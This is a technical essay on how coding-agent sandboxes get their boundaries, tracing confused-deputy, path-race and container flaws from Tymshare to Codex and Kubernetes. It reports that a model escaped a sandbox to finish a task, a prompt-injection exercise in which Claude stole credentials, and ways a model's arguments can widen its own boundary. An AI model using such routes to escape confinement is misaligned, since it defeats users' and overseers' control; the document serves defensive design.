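# Agent sandboxes whose boundaries depend on the agent's own arguments

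## How a coding agent's sandbox gets its boundary

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing tool calls, together with the program that carries them out. It reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, usually with all of the user's permissions. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agents in the code editors Cursor and Zed. Because such an agent can overwrite anything its user can, each of these products can run the agent's commands in a sandbox, where the operating system blocks any access that a list of rules does not permit. The sandbox is usually meant to let commands write only to the current project.

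In 2025 and 2026, researchers and vendors disclosed flaws in which that limit failed without any fault in the operating system. Often the program around the model had computed the limit from something the model supplied, so the model could move or remove its own boundary. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, for instance, the directory the model chose for a command became the folder the command could write to. The general pattern has been known since 1988 as the confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on an object named by someone without that authority.

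Vendors turned to sandboxes partly because users grew tired of permission prompts. Claude Code at first asked for permission before every write, command and network access. According to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of those prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. The sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because commands inside it could run without approval. Since nobody looks at most commands before they run, the boundary has to be where the user thinks it is.

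### One command, from the model to the process

Suppose a developer, Ana, starts an agent from a terminal in a folder called shop and asks it to fix a failing test. Shop is the workspace, the project folder where the user started the session and meant the agent to work. The model can only produce text, so to run the test it writes a tool call, a structured request with named arguments. Here the arguments are a command that runs the tests and a directory in which to run it.

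The harness, the ordinary program around the model, reads the call. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026), who built one harness and tested ten others, describes two controls at this point. A permission layer decides whether the call may run by checking the user's rules and, if they don't settle it, asking the user. If the call may run, the harness writes a sandbox policy, which lists what the process may read, write or contact, and starts the command under that policy. Whenever the test runner, or any program it launches, tries to open a file for writing, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the attempt against the policy. The harness then passes the command's output to the model as the result of the call.

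The permission layer has only the text of a command, which may reveal little about what the command will do. A command that runs a test suite, for example, can run any code in the project. The kernel checks the write itself, so Anthropic claims in its Claude Code documentation that the sandbox boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run". The boundary does hold whichever command the model runs, but whether the model can influence the boundary itself depends on where the harness got the policy.

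The kernel does not check every action an agent takes. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes a similar sandbox that covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tool but nothing else in the editor. When a file tool runs outside the sandbox, the harness's own code has to check each path against the limit.

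### What Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap enforce

Seatbelt is a common name for the macOS sandbox interface, which is distinct from the "App Sandbox" (Chromium, *The Mac Sandbox*). It can restrict which file paths a process may access, which hosts and ports it may contact, and which programs it may start (jmmv.dev, 2019). A harness can use Seatbelt through sandbox-exec, a command-line tool that runs a command under a profile the caller supplies. Apple's manual page, *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)*, marks the tool as deprecated, but Codex and Zed rely on it.

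One way to set the boundary on Linux is Landlock, a kernel feature that lets a process restrict itself. The process gives the kernel a set of rules, each permitting certain actions on a directory and everything beneath it, and then applies them to itself. According to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, child processes inherit the restriction, no process can remove it, and a later set of rules can only tighten it, because every set must permit an access before the kernel allows it.

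Bubblewrap is a separate program that starts a process with its own view of the file system. The caller decides what appears in that view and what is writable. Bubblewrap's developers describe it in the README as a toolkit, not a finished sandbox, with a level of protection "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap". The program that writes those arguments is therefore responsible for the security model.

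OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Terminal* describe much the same building blocks as Anthropic's and Zed's documentation. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel filter that limits which requests a process can make to the operating system.

| Product | macOS | Linux | Writable by default | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | working directory, a temporary folder, directories the user added | Anthropic |
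| Codex | Seatbelt | bubblewrap and seccomp | current directory, temporary folders | OpenAI |
| Cursor | Seatbelt | Landlock, with bubblewrap as fallback | workspace directories, temporary folders | Cursor |
| Zed | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | open project directories, a temporary location | Zed |

All of these mechanisms enforce the policy the harness wrote, and none can detect whether that policy matches the user's intention. Zed's developers partly account for this by refusing to use a copy of bubblewrap that runs with administrator rights, because its privileged set-up would work on arguments "partly derived from model-influenced input". Some influence is unavoidable because the command to run is one of the arguments, but it becomes a problem when it extends to the arguments that set the sandbox's limits.

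The products also differ in what happens when the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. By default, Claude Code fails open, meaning it runs the command without a sandbox, but a setting makes it fail closed by exiting at startup. Zed may also run the command without a sandbox and show a warning in the output. Cursor's agent goes back to asking the user.

### Paths, and the places they denote

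A path is a string that names a place in the file system. An absolute path, such as /home/ana/shop/prices.csv, starts at the top. A relative path, such as prices.csv, starts from the working directory (often "cwd", for current working directory), which is the directory where a command starts. The same relative path therefore refers to different files depending on where the command starts.

Absolute paths can be misleading too. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file system entry that redirects whoever opens it to another path. If shop contains a link called images that leads to /home/ana/photos, then /home/ana/shop/images/cat.jpg looks like a project file but is actually stored outside the project. Canonicalization fixes this by resolving a path, including any links, to the one real location it denotes. Anthropic's engineers make it a rule to resolve links before validating a path, since otherwise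 a link inside an authorized folder can lead out of it.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, traces many of the exploits against coding agents to one gap, where a check approves a name and a later step maps that name to a different object. Canonicalizing a path once does not fully close this check-to-use gap, because another process can replace a folder with a link between the check and the use.

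A writable root is a directory below which the sandbox policy permits writing. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex users can add more writable roots when a task spans several folders. At launch, the workspace, the writable root and the working directory are usually the same folder, so it is easy to write code that treats them as interchangeable. They are no longer the same once the agent runs a command in a different folder. The phrase "current directory", common in vendors' documentation, can then mean either the folder where the user started the session or the folder where this particular command starts. A boundary parameter is any value from which the harness computes the sandbox's limits. The user sets this parameter if "current directory" has the first meaning, but the model sets it if the phrase has the second.

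### Why the model's output counts as untrusted input

Joshi states the working rule that the model's "reply is a request, not a decision". Besides ordinary error, there are three reasons for this rule. A user may order something harmful. The model may do harm that nobody ordered, and Anthropic reports that its own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. An outsider may also steer the model through prompt injection, which is text in material the model reads, such as a web page or a project file, that gets it to follow someone else's instructions. A coding agent reads a lot of text by strangers, and it reads all of it through the same channel as the user's request.

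Training makes injection less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Those rates are low, but an attacker who plants text in a popular project gets many attempts. The rates also don't cover attacks that arrive through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that hid instructions to steal credentials among routine set-up steps, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, nothing about them looked out of place, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the theft.

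A sandbox is needed most when the model is already following the wrong instructions. Commey explicitly assumes that the adversary controls the model, the agent program and any code the agent writes. If the harness computes the boundary from the model's arguments, the boundary fails in exactly these sessions. It can also fail without an adversary, when the model picks an odd directory to get around an error.

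### A session started in shop

The difference between a sound and a faulty design is small enough to write down. Let *R* be the canonical path of the workspace, /home/ana/shop. The harness records it at launch, before the model has written anything. Write below(*d*) for a directory *d* and everything under it, and *T* for the temporary folders. In the sound design the writable set for every command in the session is

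*W* = below(*R*) ∪ *T*.

In the faulty design the harness builds the set afresh for each call. If *c*(*a*) is the working directory that the model wrote into call *a*, the writable set is

*W*(*a*) = below(*c*(*a*)) ∪ *T*.

Leaving the temporary folders aside, the two designs compare as follows.

| Working directory in the call | Sound design: writable | Faulty design: writable |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/shop | shop | shop |
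| /home/ana/shop/tests | shop | shop/tests |
| /home/ana/taxes | shop | taxes |
| / (the top of the file system) | shop | everything |

The upper two rows show how such a design can pass testing. As long as the model names directories inside the project, the faulty sandbox is at least as strict as the sound one. A developer who tries it on ordinary tasks sees it block commands that try to write outside the boundary, and may well conclude that it works.

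Let *p* be any path on the machine, and let *d* be the directory that contains it. The model can write a call *a* with *c*(*a*) = *d*. Then *p* lies in below(*d*), and so in *W*(*a*). Every path is therefore writable under some call, so the policy excludes no path across all possible calls. It only forbids a command from writing somewhere that doesn't match the directory it starts in, and the model chooses both. The kernel enforces each *W*(*a*) correctly, but the only limits left are those that apply to Ana's own account.

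The requirement that the faulty design breaks is one of invariance: *W* must be the same for every output the model could produce. Let *u* stand for everything the user or an administrator has supplied, such as the launch folder, the settings and any approvals. Then, for all outputs *a* and *a′*,

*W*(*u*, *a*) = *W*(*u*, *a′*).

This does not refer to attackers or to what the model is trying to do, and a developer can test it without an attack. Joshi tests harnesses with scripted replies in place of a live model. A developer could do the same here by sending two replies that differ only in the directory and comparing the resulting policies.

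Strict equality is a little stronger than safety requires. A call that only shrinks the writable set endangers nothing outside it, so it would be enough for every *W*(*u*, *a*) to stay within a bound that depends on *u* alone. Landlock's layers could enforce such a bound, since a process that has restricted itself to below(*R*) and *T* cannot gain wider access from any later ruleset. But equality is simpler to test, and it also prevents the failure in the second row of the table, where a legitimate write to another part of shop is blocked because the command started in tests.

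Invariance does not make *W* a good choice. If Ana starts the session in her home directory, the boundary never moves, but nearly all her files are inside it.

### Four routes from the model's choices to the boundary

One of the agent's arguments can determine the policy, as the working directory does in the faulty design for shop. The operating system then correctly enforces the wrong set, and the fix is to compute the set from *u* alone.

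Even when the policy is fixed, a faulty check can let a bad argument through. Suppose *R* stays at /home/ana/shop, and the model calls a file-editing tool that runs outside the operating system's sandbox. The harness must check whether the path in the call lies in below(*R*). If it only checks that the path begins with the same characters as *R*, it accepts /home/ana/shop-old, which is a different folder. Joshi records the same mistake in code that decides whether an extension comes from a trusted place. If the harness skips canonicalization, it accepts a link that leads elsewhere. In both cases the write lands outside *W*, but the invariance test would not detect the error because *W* is constant.

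Even when the policy and the check are both correct as a command runs, the command can cause damage later through a file or link that changes what another action does. A confined command may write to most of shop, and programs outside the sandbox later use those files with Ana's full rights. Zed's documentation gives the example of a build file that the agent alters and the user later runs in an ordinary terminal. Similarly, a link created inside the workspace can redirect a later write by a program that the sandbox does not cover. Claude Code and Codex therefore keep certain files inside the writable root read-only, including their own settings and parts of Git's version-control data. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit Claude Code's settings could grant itself permissions. Such lists help only with files that someone thought to include, and they can hardly include a build file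 that the agent has been asked to edit.

Finally, a tool call may carry a switch that controls whether the policy applies at all. Claude Code has a parameter that lets the model retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In the manual mode the user must approve the retry, in the automatic mode a second model judges the command, and in the most permissive mode the retry runs without a prompt. A setting makes the harness ignore the parameter altogether. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* describes a comparable request, which needs the user's approval. In the example, the writable set is *W* with the switch off and everything Ana can write to with it on. Unless Ana herself must approve the switch before it takes effect, the boundary again depends on the model's output. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had no such switch. The whole agent ran inside a virtual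 machine, and no process outside had the authority to grant an exception.

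## The confused deputy and the capability answer, 1988 to 2010

*The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, describes how a user of a shared computer destroyed its billing records by giving a compiler the wrong file name. This happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The incident convinced him that operating systems needed a different way to refer to files.

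### A compiler with two sources of authority

The compiler was stored in a system directory called SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, and stored them in a SYSX file called STAT. To let the compiler write to STAT, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory.

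SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. One user learned this name and supplied it as the name of the debugging file. The compiler then tried to open BILL for writing, and the operating system allowed this because the compiler had the license. The debugging output replaced the billing information.

No permission check malfunctioned. Let *U* be the set of files the user could write and *H* the set of files in SYSX. In simplified form, the compiler could write a file *f* whenever

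*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *H*.

The user was allowed to run the compiler and to give it a file name, which is only text. BILL was not in *U*, but it was in *H*, so the operating system correctly applied its rule and opened the file. Tymshare needed a narrower rule that allowed debugging output to go only to a file in *U* and statistics only to STAT. But the compiler's request did not indicate which of the two it was writing. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to keep the two authorities separate.

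Hardy considered several checks that programmers could have added to the compiler, and rejected them all. It could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it. It could refuse only BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the compiler would need updating whenever a new one appeared. Moving BILL elsewhere would still have left STAT exposed.

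The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when Tymshare added the license. To notice the error, someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare eventually fixed this with a system call for "switching hats", which let a program choose the authority behind a request. The compiler could then ask to open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, and the request would fail because BILL is not in *U*. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the system also had authority mechanisms for things other than files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalize the fix.

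### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler got the file's name from the user but its permission to write to that file from a separate license. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) developed this into a general argument about how systems represent permissions. In its retelling, the compiler has permission to write to BILL for billing purposes, a simplification acknowledged in a footnote. In Hardy's original, the compiler needed to write to only one other file but had permission to write to the whole directory, which included BILL.

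Permissions are often drawn as a table with a row for each program or person and a column for each file. Part of the table for Tymshare, including the user's own debugging file, debug.txt, would look like this.

| | debug.txt | STAT | BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | write | none | none |
| The compiler, run by the user | write | write | write |

An access list is one column of the table, stored with a file, and it lists who may use that file. A capability list is one row, stored with a program, and it lists what that program may use. Together, the access lists contain the same entries as the capability lists, so many people concluded that the two designs were equivalent. Miller and colleagues call this a myth, because the table doesn't record how permissions change or how a program refers to a file.

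An access list points from a file to the people who may use it. A program that needs the file must refer to it some other way, such as by a path, which anyone can write down whether or not they may use the file. A capability points the other way, from the program to the file. It is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it. Miller and colleagues call this property "No Designation Without Authority", and access lists cannot provide it.

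They also introduce the term ambient authority, for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a door that has no key and opens by itself for anyone deemed worthy. Ordinary file permissions on Unix systems, such as Linux and macOS, work this way. A program asks to open a path without presenting a credential, and whether the request succeeds depends on which account the program runs under. The compiler's authority over SYSX was also ambient, so the compiler could use the license without anyone deciding that it should.

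Capabilities remove ambient authority as a side effect. A program has to name an object in every request, and if it can do so only by presenting a capability, it always selects the authority it uses.

### The same compiler with an open file

In Hardy's capability solution, the user gives the compiler a reference to a file instead of the file's name.

1. When Tymshare installs the compiler, it gives it a capability to write STAT and no license over SYSX.
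2. The user opens debug.txt with the user's own rights and receives a capability to write it.
3. The user starts the compiler and passes it that capability.
4. The compiler writes statistics through the capability from Tymshare and debugging output through the one from the user.

A user who tries to open BILL fails at the second step, because the operating system checks only the user's rights and the compiler has not yet started. The compiler needs no list of forbidden names, and it has no access to BILL even if it contains a bug.

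Unix users do something similar whenever they redirect a command's output to a file. The shell, the program that reads their commands, opens the file, and the command inherits a file descriptor, a number that refers to the open file. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly equivalent to capabilities, although access lists still control the channel processes use to send descriptors to each other.

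Separate references help only if the program keeps track of what each one is for. Miller and colleagues describe a deputy that tries every key it has on a locked door. If one of them opens the door, the deputy has again used an authority for a purpose its giver did not intend.

### Confinement and revocation

One of the critics' two standard objections to capabilities was that nobody could confine them, since any program with a capability could hand it to another. In 1984 the security researcher W. E. Boebert illustrated this with a system that had a secret and a public level. A program at the public level has a capability to write to a public file, and it stores that capability in the file. A program at the secret level reads the file, obtains the capability and uses it to copy secrets into the file, where public programs can read them.

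Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store a capability as ordinary data. In most capability systems the kernel keeps the two apart, so permission to read data from a file does not include permission to take a capability out of it. A program also needs a capability to the recipient before it can pass anything on. A program is therefore isolated if nothing outside can reach it. KeyKOS, the capability system Hardy worked on, achieved confinement in practice, and researchers later proved that a design of this type could enforce it. The objection holds for systems in which a capability is a string of bits, unless their designers add further protection.

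The other objection was that nobody could revoke a capability. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have temporary access to a file. Miller and colleagues have her create a forwarder, an object that passes Bob's requests on to the file, and give Bob a capability to the forwarder alone. When she switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file, and neither can anyone he has passed it to. This technique dates from 1974. However, Alice has to set up the forwarder before she grants access, and each request takes an extra step unless the system caches the result.

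These replies did not persuade everyone. Miller (2003), in *Notice of New Thread*, reported that the USENIX Security conference had rejected the paper. In a mailing-list exchange about the paper, Frantz (2015), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. The complaint seems unfair to the reply on revocation, which needs only ordinary capabilities and was almost thirty years old at the time. The reply on confinement does depend on a particular kind of capability system, but most designers had built that kind.

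### What a correct capability still lets through

Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities eliminate a common type of confused deputy problem, in which someone names a resource they are not allowed to access. In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that other types remain. They call a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot influence what ends up there or could have written the same thing directly.

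By this definition, capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, because the user cannot obtain a reference to BILL to pass on. They do not stop an attack in which the deputy chooses the right location but copies the attacker's text into it, as when a web server puts a visitor's input into a protected database. The deputy uses exactly the authority it was meant to use, but the content is wrong. Capabilities also fail when the attacker's input only determines which of two values the deputy writes.

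Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities would stop every confused deputy attack, but these conditions essentially forbid the deputy from holding any reference the attacker would want to misuse. They concede that a language with those restrictions would be useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose tracking where each value came from and blocking writes that an attacker has influenced, which adds extra work while the program runs.

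A coding agent faces the same limit: a capability for shop would still let it alter a build file that Ana later runs.

### Capsicum

Capabilities remained mostly a feature of research systems until *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) added them to FreeBSD, a widely used version of Unix. A program starts normally, opens what it needs and then makes a system call to enter capability mode. From then on it can use only the file descriptors it has and any that other processes send it. Its child processes inherit the restriction, and neither it nor they can leave the mode.

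In capability mode a process loses access to global namespaces, the sets of names that mean the same thing to every program on the machine, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. If the process asks for /home/ana/taxes by its path, the kernel won't open it. Capsicum enforces the restriction on paths in the single kernel function that handles all path lookups, so it also catches indirect lookups, such as when a process runs a program from a descriptor and the program file contains the path of another file it needs.

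Capsicum also limits what a process can do with each descriptor. A Capsicum capability is a descriptor with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. A process can derive a new capability from one it holds, but only with the same rights or fewer.

Many programs need a whole folder of files, and opening each one in advance would be impractical. Capsicum therefore lets a process use a descriptor for a directory to open the files below it. With a descriptor for /home/ana/shop, a process can open prices.csv but not /home/ana/shop/prices.csv, because absolute paths are global names, which Capsicum blocks even when they lead to a permitted file. The process also cannot open files relative to its working directory, so it has to specify the descriptor it is using.

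The original design also rejected any path containing "..", the notation for the directory one level up. Watson and colleagues accepted this loss of flexibility because only preventing a process from going above the top of the folder would not have been safe. Two cooperating processes could rearrange the folders during a lookup so that the check always passed. FreeBSD's *Allow some dotdot lookups in capability mode* later relaxed the rule. The kernel now records the directories it has passed through and permits a step up only to one of those. According to the manual text quoted in FreeBSD's *Limiting Capsicum capabilities rights*, a mailing-list thread, the limit also applies to symbolic links, and the working directory still cannot be used as a starting point. Linux and the programming language Go have since added their own ways of opening files relative to a directory.

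### The cost of adapting real programs

Watson and colleagues tested the design by adapting existing programs.

| Program | Code added | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump, which displays network traffic | about ten lines | could no longer look up host names |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | two lines | kept some rights it did not need |
| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines, about 16% of the program | needed dividing into two processes |
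| Chromium, a web browser | about 100 lines | depended on an existing division into processes |

The trouble with tcpdump came from a library that read a configuration file only when it first needed to look up a name. By then the program was in capability mode and could not open the file. The team had a separate local service do the lookups instead. With gzip, they failed to pass the user's chosen compression level into the sandbox, and the compiler gave no warning. They discovered the mistake after the sandboxed version ran surprisingly faster than the original. After the fix, the sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds to each run.

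The slowdown was therefore a minor problem. Watson and colleagues call programmability the "single largest problem", because a programmer has to split one program into several that exchange messages, and then decide whether the split improves security.

"Capsicum: Practical Capabilities for UNIX" compares Capsicum with the other sandboxes Chromium used. The Seatbelt version took 560 lines of code and the Windows version over 22,000. The paper's main criticism of Seatbelt is that developers write its policy separately from the code that relies on it, so the two may not match. Capsicum avoids this by putting the restrictions in the program itself, but that leaves no separate policy to inspect.

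The need to adapt programs is a serious obstacle for a coding agent, which has to run whatever compiler or test suite a project uses. Most of these expect to open ordinary paths. A later proposal on FreeBSD's code-review site would let unmodified programs run in capability mode from the start by interpreting their paths relative to directories that a parent process has chosen. Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap already work with unmodified programs, but their users have to describe the boundary separately.

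### From the compiler to the harness

A harness is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It runs with Ana's rights, which cover all her files, and it takes paths from a model that may be following a stranger's instructions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies Hardy's description of two masters to agents. One master is the person who installed the agent, and the other is whatever remote content or tool description it last retrieved. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content gets to use the user's authority. If a web page gets the model to name one of Ana's tax files, an unrestricted file tool can open it because Ana can.

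Unlike Tymshare's user, Ana already has every right the harness has, so some definitions of the problem fit her case poorly. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent may access a resource but the user who gave it the task may not, as when an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salary. That condition never holds for Ana's files. The person without the right is whoever wrote the web page, and the operating system has no record of that person. Hardy's hat-switching call would not help, since a request made on Ana's authority would still reach her tax files. The harness has to keep a separate record of the smaller authority she meant to delegate, such as the writable set *W*.

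The model is also a different kind of deputy from the compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process instructions and data as a single sequence of text. David C argues that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, and recommends limiting the model's actions with ordinary, deterministic code. The harness consists of such code, so developers can still apply the classical remedies there.

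The Tymshare case differs from cases where the model's path sets the rule. Tymshare's user chose a file but had no influence over *U* or *H*, so the compiler could not write outside those two sets, whatever name the user typed. In the Codex flaw described in the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, the model's working directory set the limit. The equivalent at Tymshare would have been a license covering whichever directory the user typed.

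Capabilities alone would not prevent this. If a harness opened whatever directory the model named and gave the descriptor to a command in capability mode, the kernel would confine the command to a directory the model had chosen. Hardy's solution worked because the user had to open the debugging file with the user's own rights before the compiler became involved. For shop, the harness would have to open /home/ana/shop when Ana starts the session and derive every later descriptor from that one. The model could still supply names, but the kernel would look them up only below the directory Ana had chosen.

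## Path checks, links and containers, 1996 to 2025

Few programs keep a directory open this way. Most check the text of a path and then pass the same text to the operating system, which looks it up again. By then the path may lead somewhere else. Two American research projects had described such flaws by 1978. In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), Bishop and Dilger worked out when an attacker can exploit them.

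### Check, change, use

Their first example is a Unix program that runs with the rights of root, the administrator account, on behalf of an ordinary user. The program saves output to a file the user names, and it should write only where the user could have written without its help. It therefore checks whether the user may write to that path, which Hardy's compiler did not do, and opens the file as root only if so. But the user can get around this by replacing the file with a link to a protected one after the check but before the program opens it. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw.

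In general, the sequence has three steps.

1. A program looks up the name *n*, finds the object *o*₁ and confirms that the requester may use it.
2. Another process changes the file system so that *n* leads to *o*₂.
3. The program uses *n*, and the operating system acts on *o*₂, which nobody has checked.

Repeating the check does not help, since some interval always remains between the last check and the use.

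Bishop and Dilger show that an attack requires two conditions. The "programming condition" is that the program has such an interval. The "environmental condition" is that an attacker can change what the name refers to during it. Let *w*(*x*) be true if an untrusted user can change what *x* refers to in the interval. For a file *f* inside nested folders *d*₁ to *dₙ*, they prove that

*w*(*d*₁/*d*₂/…/*dₙ*/*f*) = *w*(*d*₁) ∨ *w*(*d*₂) ∨ … ∨ *w*(*dₙ*) ∨ *w*(*f*),

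where ∨ means "or". One changeable folder anywhere along the path is therefore enough. If part of the path is a symbolic link, every folder on the way to the link's target counts too.

An administrator can often rule out the environmental condition by letting only trusted users write to the folders involved. Ana cannot do this in shop, because the agent has to create, rename and delete folders there. If one of the agent's processes is running while the harness checks a path below shop, that process can change where the path leads. The harness instead has to eliminate the interval between checking a path and using it.

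If a program opens a file once, then checks it and writes to it through the same file descriptor, no other process can redirect the write. Bishop and Dilger compare a path to an indirect pointer and a descriptor to a direct one, since the kernel has to go through every folder in a path to reach the file.

Bishop and Dilger also built a tool that searched source code for pairs of operations on the same name. In sendmail, a widely used mail program, it reported 24 possible intervals, and manual analysis confirmed five. One let a user loosen the permissions on a protected file, which could expose other people's mail. Sendmail 8.7 fixed this by changing the permissions through a descriptor. Detecting such flaws is undecidable in general, meaning no tool can do it correctly for every program.

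### A sandbox that checked system calls

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the same gap in Janus, a sandbox for untrusted programs. When a confined process made a sensitive system call, such as a request to open a file, a kernel module paused the process while a separate program checked the call against the policy. If the policy allowed the call, the kernel carried it out. The kernel looked up the path only after the check, so a change in between could lead it to carry out a call that the policy forbade.

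Programmers already knew about races involving links, but Garfinkel lists several others. If a process asks for a relative path that goes up two levels with "..", a second process can move the first one's working directory closer to the top of the file system after the check, so that the same path leads out of the permitted area. Races can also occur between threads, which are parts of one process that run at the same time. While one thread waits for approval, another can change the working directory they share or overwrite the text of the path in memory.

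Moving a directory is a problem even for a program that holds it open. The program's descriptor still refers to the same directory, but ".." may now lead to a different parent.

Many sandboxes canonicalized a path before checking it, but Garfinkel points out that what the path referred to could still change between the check and the use. Canonicalization was also hard to get right. Janus at first did it outside the kernel and missed some details, such as that two processes can have different root directories. The developers then had the kernel canonicalize each path for the confined process. This removed several hundred lines from the program that applied the policy and made the canonical path accurate, but only at the moment of the check.

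Restricting links did not work either. Garfinkel goes through three rules:

- If a process may not create links to forbidden files, it can still rename links that already exist.
- If it may not create or rename links at all, it can rename a folder that contains one.
- If the kernel refuses to open a path that ends in a link, a folder earlier in the path can still be a link.

A safe method was to follow the path one component at a time, reading each link and entering each directory before looking up the next name. A process's working directory is normally private, so other processes could not change the starting point of each step. But ordinary programs don't open files this way. Janus would have had to force them to, or make them send their requests to a trusted helper that opened files this way for them.

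Garfinkel suggested that moving the file policy into the kernel could eliminate the race. Landlock and Seatbelt work this way, so a coding agent's sandboxed commands are much less exposed to the race than file tools that run outside the sandbox.

### Three container flaws

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the file system but shares the host machine's kernel. Docker builds and runs containers. Kubernetes manages them across many machines and runs a program called the kubelet on each one. Both commonly use a smaller program, runc, to start a container's processes. All these programs run outside the container with extensive rights on the host, and they often have to look up paths whose contents the container controls.

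| Flaw | Who chose the path | Who controlled where it led | What resolved it, and with what rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| docker cp, CVE-2018-15664 | the user copying files | a process in the container | Docker's background service, as root on the host |
| Kubernetes subPath, CVE-2021-25741 | whoever configured the container | containers sharing the storage | the kubelet and a mount utility, with host privileges |
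| runc's starting directory, CVE-2024-21626 | whoever configured the container or ran a command in it | the author of the container image or a process in the container | runc, usually as root |

The command docker cp copies files between a container and the host. Docker resolved the path as though from inside the container, so a link to the top of the file system led to the top of the container's own files. A little later, it opened the resolved path from the host. Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, reported that a process in the container could add a link between these two steps, and Docker would follow it on the host as root. A Docker developer, Tõnis Tiigi, had raised the possibility earlier, but the interval was thought too short to exploit. In Sarai's test of reading host files, 2 of 336 attempts succeeded within about ten seconds.

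In a comment on Red Hat's record of the flaw, *CVE-2018-15664 docker* (Pardo, 2019), Riccardo Schirone explains that Docker's function returned a path guaranteed to be inside the container only "at the time of the call". To exploit this, an attacker had to wait for someone to run docker cp, perhaps several times. Stopping the container before copying removed the race, because none of its processes could then change the path.

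An attacker could write to the host more easily than read from it. When Docker copied files into a container, it unpacked them in a helper process that first confined itself with chroot, a system call that makes a directory the top of a process's file system. The helper confined itself to the destination's parent folder, which was under the container's control. If that folder had become a link, the helper confined itself to a directory on the host instead, and the rest of the attack always succeeded. As in the faulty design for shop, the untrusted party could choose the limits.

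The fix, *Pass root to chroot to for chroot Untar*, confined the helper to the container's top directory, which a process in the container could not replace, and treated the destination as a path below it. Docker released the fix in version 18.09.7 on 27 June 2019, a month after Sarai's disclosure.

Even when a process was confined to the container's files, running code from them was unsafe. Go's *Moby Docker cp broken with debian containers* records a separate flaw in early releases of Docker 19.03 that let a process inside such a chroot load and run a code library from the container.

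### A repair undone, and a directory left open

The Kubernetes flaw of 2021 bypassed a careful earlier repair. Containers can share a volume, a storage folder on the host, and a setting called subPath limits a container to one part of it. Before that repair, the kubelet appended the subPath to the volume's location and mounted the result, making that folder appear inside the container. One container could put a link at the subPath, and the next container would then receive a folder from elsewhere on the host.

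Kubernetes (2018) describes the fixes its security team considered. Resolving the path, checking it and then passing it on would have left time for the path to change after the check. Mounting the folder inside a chroot was difficult to support on every system. Mounting the folder first and checking its origin afterwards was difficult to do for every type of storage.

The team eventually had the kubelet open the path one component at a time from the top of the volume and refuse any links. The kubelet then mounted the folder through a special path that Linux provides for every open file descriptor. Even if a user then replaced the folder, that path still led to the one the kubelet had opened.

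This failed because the utility that carried out the mount canonicalized the special path by default. That turned the reference to an open folder back into an ordinary name, which the utility then looked up again. Programmers usually canonicalize paths to make a check safer, but here it reopened the gap. Google (2021) found that a container could repeatedly swap a folder and a link until the kubelet's lookup found the folder and the utility's lookup found the link. The fix was an option that stopped the utility from canonicalizing the path.

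*CVE-2021-25741* (Cullen, 2021), the official advisory, rates the flaw as high severity. The flaw mattered most where administrators had restricted direct mounting of host folders, because it gave a container similar access anyway. Kubernetes fixed it in version 1.22.2 and in updates to three older release lines.

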